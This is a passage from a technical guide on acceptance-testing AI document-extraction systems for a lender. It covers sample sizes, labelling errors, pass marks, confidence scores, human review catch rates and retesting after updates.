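independent fields. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so 12,000 fields carry about as much information as 2,450 independent ones. If the system made no errors, the lender could claim a field error rate below about 0.12%, not 0.025%.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured this divisor, known as the design effect, on short receipts and forms that Claude Sonnet 5 had read. It ranged from 1.84 to 2.45, so the fields held roughly as much information as half that many independent fields.

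The lender can get more information from the same amount of labelling by spreading it over more files. If it labels 10 fields in each of 1,200 files, the total is still 12,000 fields, but the divisor falls to 1.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 6,300 independent fields. But the lender can no longer tell how many files are entirely correct.

### Labelling twice

Labelling usually takes the most time. Ferguson and colleagues recorded about 0.3 hours per credit agreement with 13 fields, 0.7 hours per résumé with 31 fields and 8 hours per company filing with 369 fields when labelling their benchmark. At the résumé rate, 300 documents would take 210 hours, or 420 hours if two people label each one.

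The second labelling matters because errors in the answer key get counted as system errors. If 1% of the key is wrong and the system misreads 0.5% of values, the two will disagree on about 1.5%. The system would fail a 1% error limit even though its true error rate is 0.5%.

Clinical researchers have long dealt with this through double data entry. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines the method as two people entering the data independently and a third settling any differences. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a treatment for intestinal worms, calls double entry far superior to single entry or checking by eye.

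Without such care, answer keys can be wrong. Goh and Mueller found many errors in every public dataset of this kind that they examined. In one, the date of an exam was labelled as someone's date of birth. In another, the answer given for the end date of a lease was a legal clause.

Automatic scoring also introduces errors. When people rechecked Gurram's receipts, they found that 21% of the values the scoring program had marked wrong were right. The lender should therefore recheck every value where the system and the answer key disagree. It should also recheck some where they agree, since the labellers and the system may have made the same mistake.

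### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark specifies the number of documents to test and the number of errors allowed. Under each plan in the table, a system that makes errors in 1% of documents has at most a 5% chance of passing. The plans differ in how likely better systems are to pass.

| Documents | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
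|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 913 | 4 | 52% | Over 99% |

Good systems therefore often fail a small test. With 299 documents, a system with half the error rate the lender allows still fails 78% of the time. A lender that can't afford 900 labelled files has to accept a looser limit or risk rejecting good products.

The lender must finalise the plan before it sees any results, and it can't keep retesting until a system passes. A system right at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The chance that at least one system passes is the same if five such systems each take the test once on separate samples.

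### Comparing candidates on the same documents

Running every candidate on the same files makes differences easier to see, because a hard file is hard for all of them. Suppose system A gets 360 of 400 files fully right and system B gets 346, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Both are right on 336 files and wrong on 30, which leaves 24 that only A gets right and 10 that only B gets right.

Only those 34 files tell the two systems apart. The standard error of the difference is

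√(24 + 10 − (24 − 10)²/400) / 400 = 1.4 points,

so A's lead is about 2.4 standard errors. If each system had read its own separate sample of 400 files, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the same lead could easily be chance.

The lender should also read the 34 files. If the 10 that only B gets right are all handwritten, B may be the better choice for a branch that receives many handwritten forms.

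### Confidence scores

Few systems will be accurate enough to run unchecked, so many organisations use a confidence score, which estimates how likely each extracted value is to be right. They automatically accept values that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person.

The simplest score comes from asking the model how sure it is, but this works poorly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested it at the Singapore bank OCBC on public sets of invoices and advertising orders. When no more than 10% of accepted values could be wrong, only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields could be accepted using the models' own scores. Asking the same question five times didn't help much, because a model often gives the same wrong answer each time.

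Jin and colleagues then built a score based on whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field usually appears, and whether the value passes checks such as agreement with a second model. The score let through 49% to 72% of fields at the same 10% limit. That limit is loose for financial records, and at 5% the score let through only 28% of the fields on real invoices.

Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which develops CONSTRUCT, the scoring method they tested. CONSTRUCT sends the document and the extracted values to a second model five times, with different instructions. In some calls the model rates the whole output, and in others it rates each field or lists the doubtful ones. CONSTRUCT averages the ratings for each field. Its document score also uses the harmonic mean of the field ratings, which one low rating can pull down sharply. For example, ratings of 0.95, 0.95,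 0.95 and 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.17.

Goh and Mueller compared scoring methods using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for all five models on all four datasets. However, the datasets contain digital text, so the results don't show how well CONSTRUCT would work on bad scans.

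Goh and Mueller also say that such scores let companies review 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. In their own benchmark, however, GPT-5 got every field right in only 30% to 76% of documents, depending on the dataset, so at least 24% of documents in each dataset needed a correction.

Simple arithmetic can identify other accuracy claims that are too high to be true. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of invoice fields with the highest confidence, but only about 73.3% of all fields were correct. Even if the confidence score ranked every correct field first, accuracy on that 80% would be at most 73.3/80, or 91.6%, so the published figure can't be right.

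### Confidence on unfamiliar documents

A confidence score can fail on atypical documents, just as the extraction can. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a score on invoices and other business documents, then tested it on two kinds of form that were absent from the training data. The table shows the results when they accepted only values with a score of at least 0.90.

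| Documents | All values correct | Share accepted | Accepted values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 60% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Shareholder notices, new to the score | 77% | 34% | 81.9% |
| Foreign-agent registrations, new to the score | 86% | 16% | 97.7% |

A high score was a good sign that a value was correct on the familiar documents, but it meant very little on the shareholder notices, where accepted values were only about five points more accurate than the values overall. AUROC fell from 0.94 on the familiar documents to 0.61 on the notices. The failure was in the score, since the extraction itself was more accurate on the notices than on the familiar documents.

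A few labels from the new documents can help. Harikrishnan and colleagues also used a score to estimate whether the system had found the right place on the page. After they retrained the score on about 120 labelled fields, its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on the shareholder notices and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the registrations.

For each rare kind of document, an acceptance test should report the share of values that the system accepts automatically and the error rate among those values. An overall error rate would not show that a system confidently accepts values it has misread from faxes.

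A firm guarantee on the error rate greatly reduces the share of fields that can be accepted automatically. Gurram's ordinary method for setting the threshold, with a 10% limit on errors, accepted about 32% of receipt fields. The average error rate met the limit, but nearly half of the repeated trials exceeded it. A stricter method, which guaranteed that limit with 90% confidence and treated whole documents as the independent units, accepted only 6%.

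### How well people catch the errors

Sending a doubtful value to a clerk helps only if the clerk notices that it is wrong. If e is the system's error rate, s the share of errors that the score sends to review and h the share of those that the reviewer corrects, the final error rate is

e × (1 − s × h).

Suppose 3% of values are wrong and the score sends 60% of those errors to review. With perfect reviewers, 1.2% of values are still wrong after review. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors they see, 2.4% are still wrong, and review has removed a fifth of the errors.

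A catch rate of one third is realistic in some settings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automatic checks on clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Checking a message is harder than comparing one number with a page, so clerks who check single fields may do better.

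The closest evidence on extraction is *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. They showed 2,784 people tables from companies' emissions reports and asked them to check figures that an AI had extracted. People's existing attitude to AI best predicted how many errors they caught. They also accepted more mistakes when correcting one took extra effort, so a review screen should make correcting a value as easy as accepting it.

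People also make many errors when they extract data without AI, so having them review AI output can still be an improvement. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot study in which two medical researchers were 85% accurate when they checked AI output and 80% accurate when they extracted the data alone. Checking was also 27% faster, but 15% of the values were still wrong after expert review.

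*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* also found that AI-assisted work was faster than manual work and at least as accurate. It suggests that a tired reader may stop at the first plausible value in a long record or miss a mention, while the AI shows them a candidate value.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the fields where the system is weakest. On ultrasound reports, *Who Fails Where?* (2026) found that a model was 97% accurate on dates and 93% on numbers, but only 77% on fields where it had to choose a category. Simple rules can catch many bad dates, such as 31 February, but they can't catch a wrong category when it is one of the allowed options.

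A second AI model might do some of the checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. It caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600).

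An older test shows why the lookups matter. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped rows and columns in a table of extracted data, which made 40 cells wrong. The model that checked the table missed all 40 errors and cited page numbers for the wrong values.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their queue, then removing any they miss. If they catch 70 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. The organisation should also check a random sample of the values the system accepted automatically, because no reviewer would otherwise see them. When people audited 149 of the values Gurram's method had accepted, they found two errors, a rate of 1.3% with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 4.8%.

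### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the version of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software that were tested. In the dental-notes study, changing only the prompt moved one model's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.66. The lender should therefore ask the vendor to announce updates and rerun the test after each one.

Running the old and new versions of a model on the same files shows what an update broke as well as what it fixed. Suppose the update fixes errors in 12 of 300 files and introduces errors in 9 that were previously correct. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if those 9 files are all amended loan agreements, a lender may want to keep the old version.

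The more often a test set is used to choose between prompts, the more the best score overstates true accuracy, an effect known as the winner's curse. If a developer tries 20 prompts on 300 files, all with a true accuracy of 95% and independent errors, the best will score about 97.2% on average. Gurram found a similar effect when a confidence score and its threshold were fitted on the same data: 12.7% of accepted values were wrong, above the 10% limit. With separate data for each step, the error rate was 9.2%. An organisation should therefore keep one set of files for trying out prompts and another that it opens only for the final test, and replace the second set from time to time.

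A system's overall error rate can change without any change to the software, because the mix of documents changes. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of printed files and 12% of handwritten ones. If handwritten files rise from 5% to 30% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.6% to 4.3%. A lender that has recorded the two rates separately can calculate this without a new test. It can't do this for a new kind of form, because it has no error rate for that form.

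Small regular samples can catch such changes. Suppose the lender checks 50 random files a month and investigates if 3 or more contain an error. While the true error rate is 1%, this raises a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the check has a 46% chance of catching it in the first month and an 84% chance of catching it within three months. During those three months, one file in twenty would go into the register with an error unless a reviewer corrected it.
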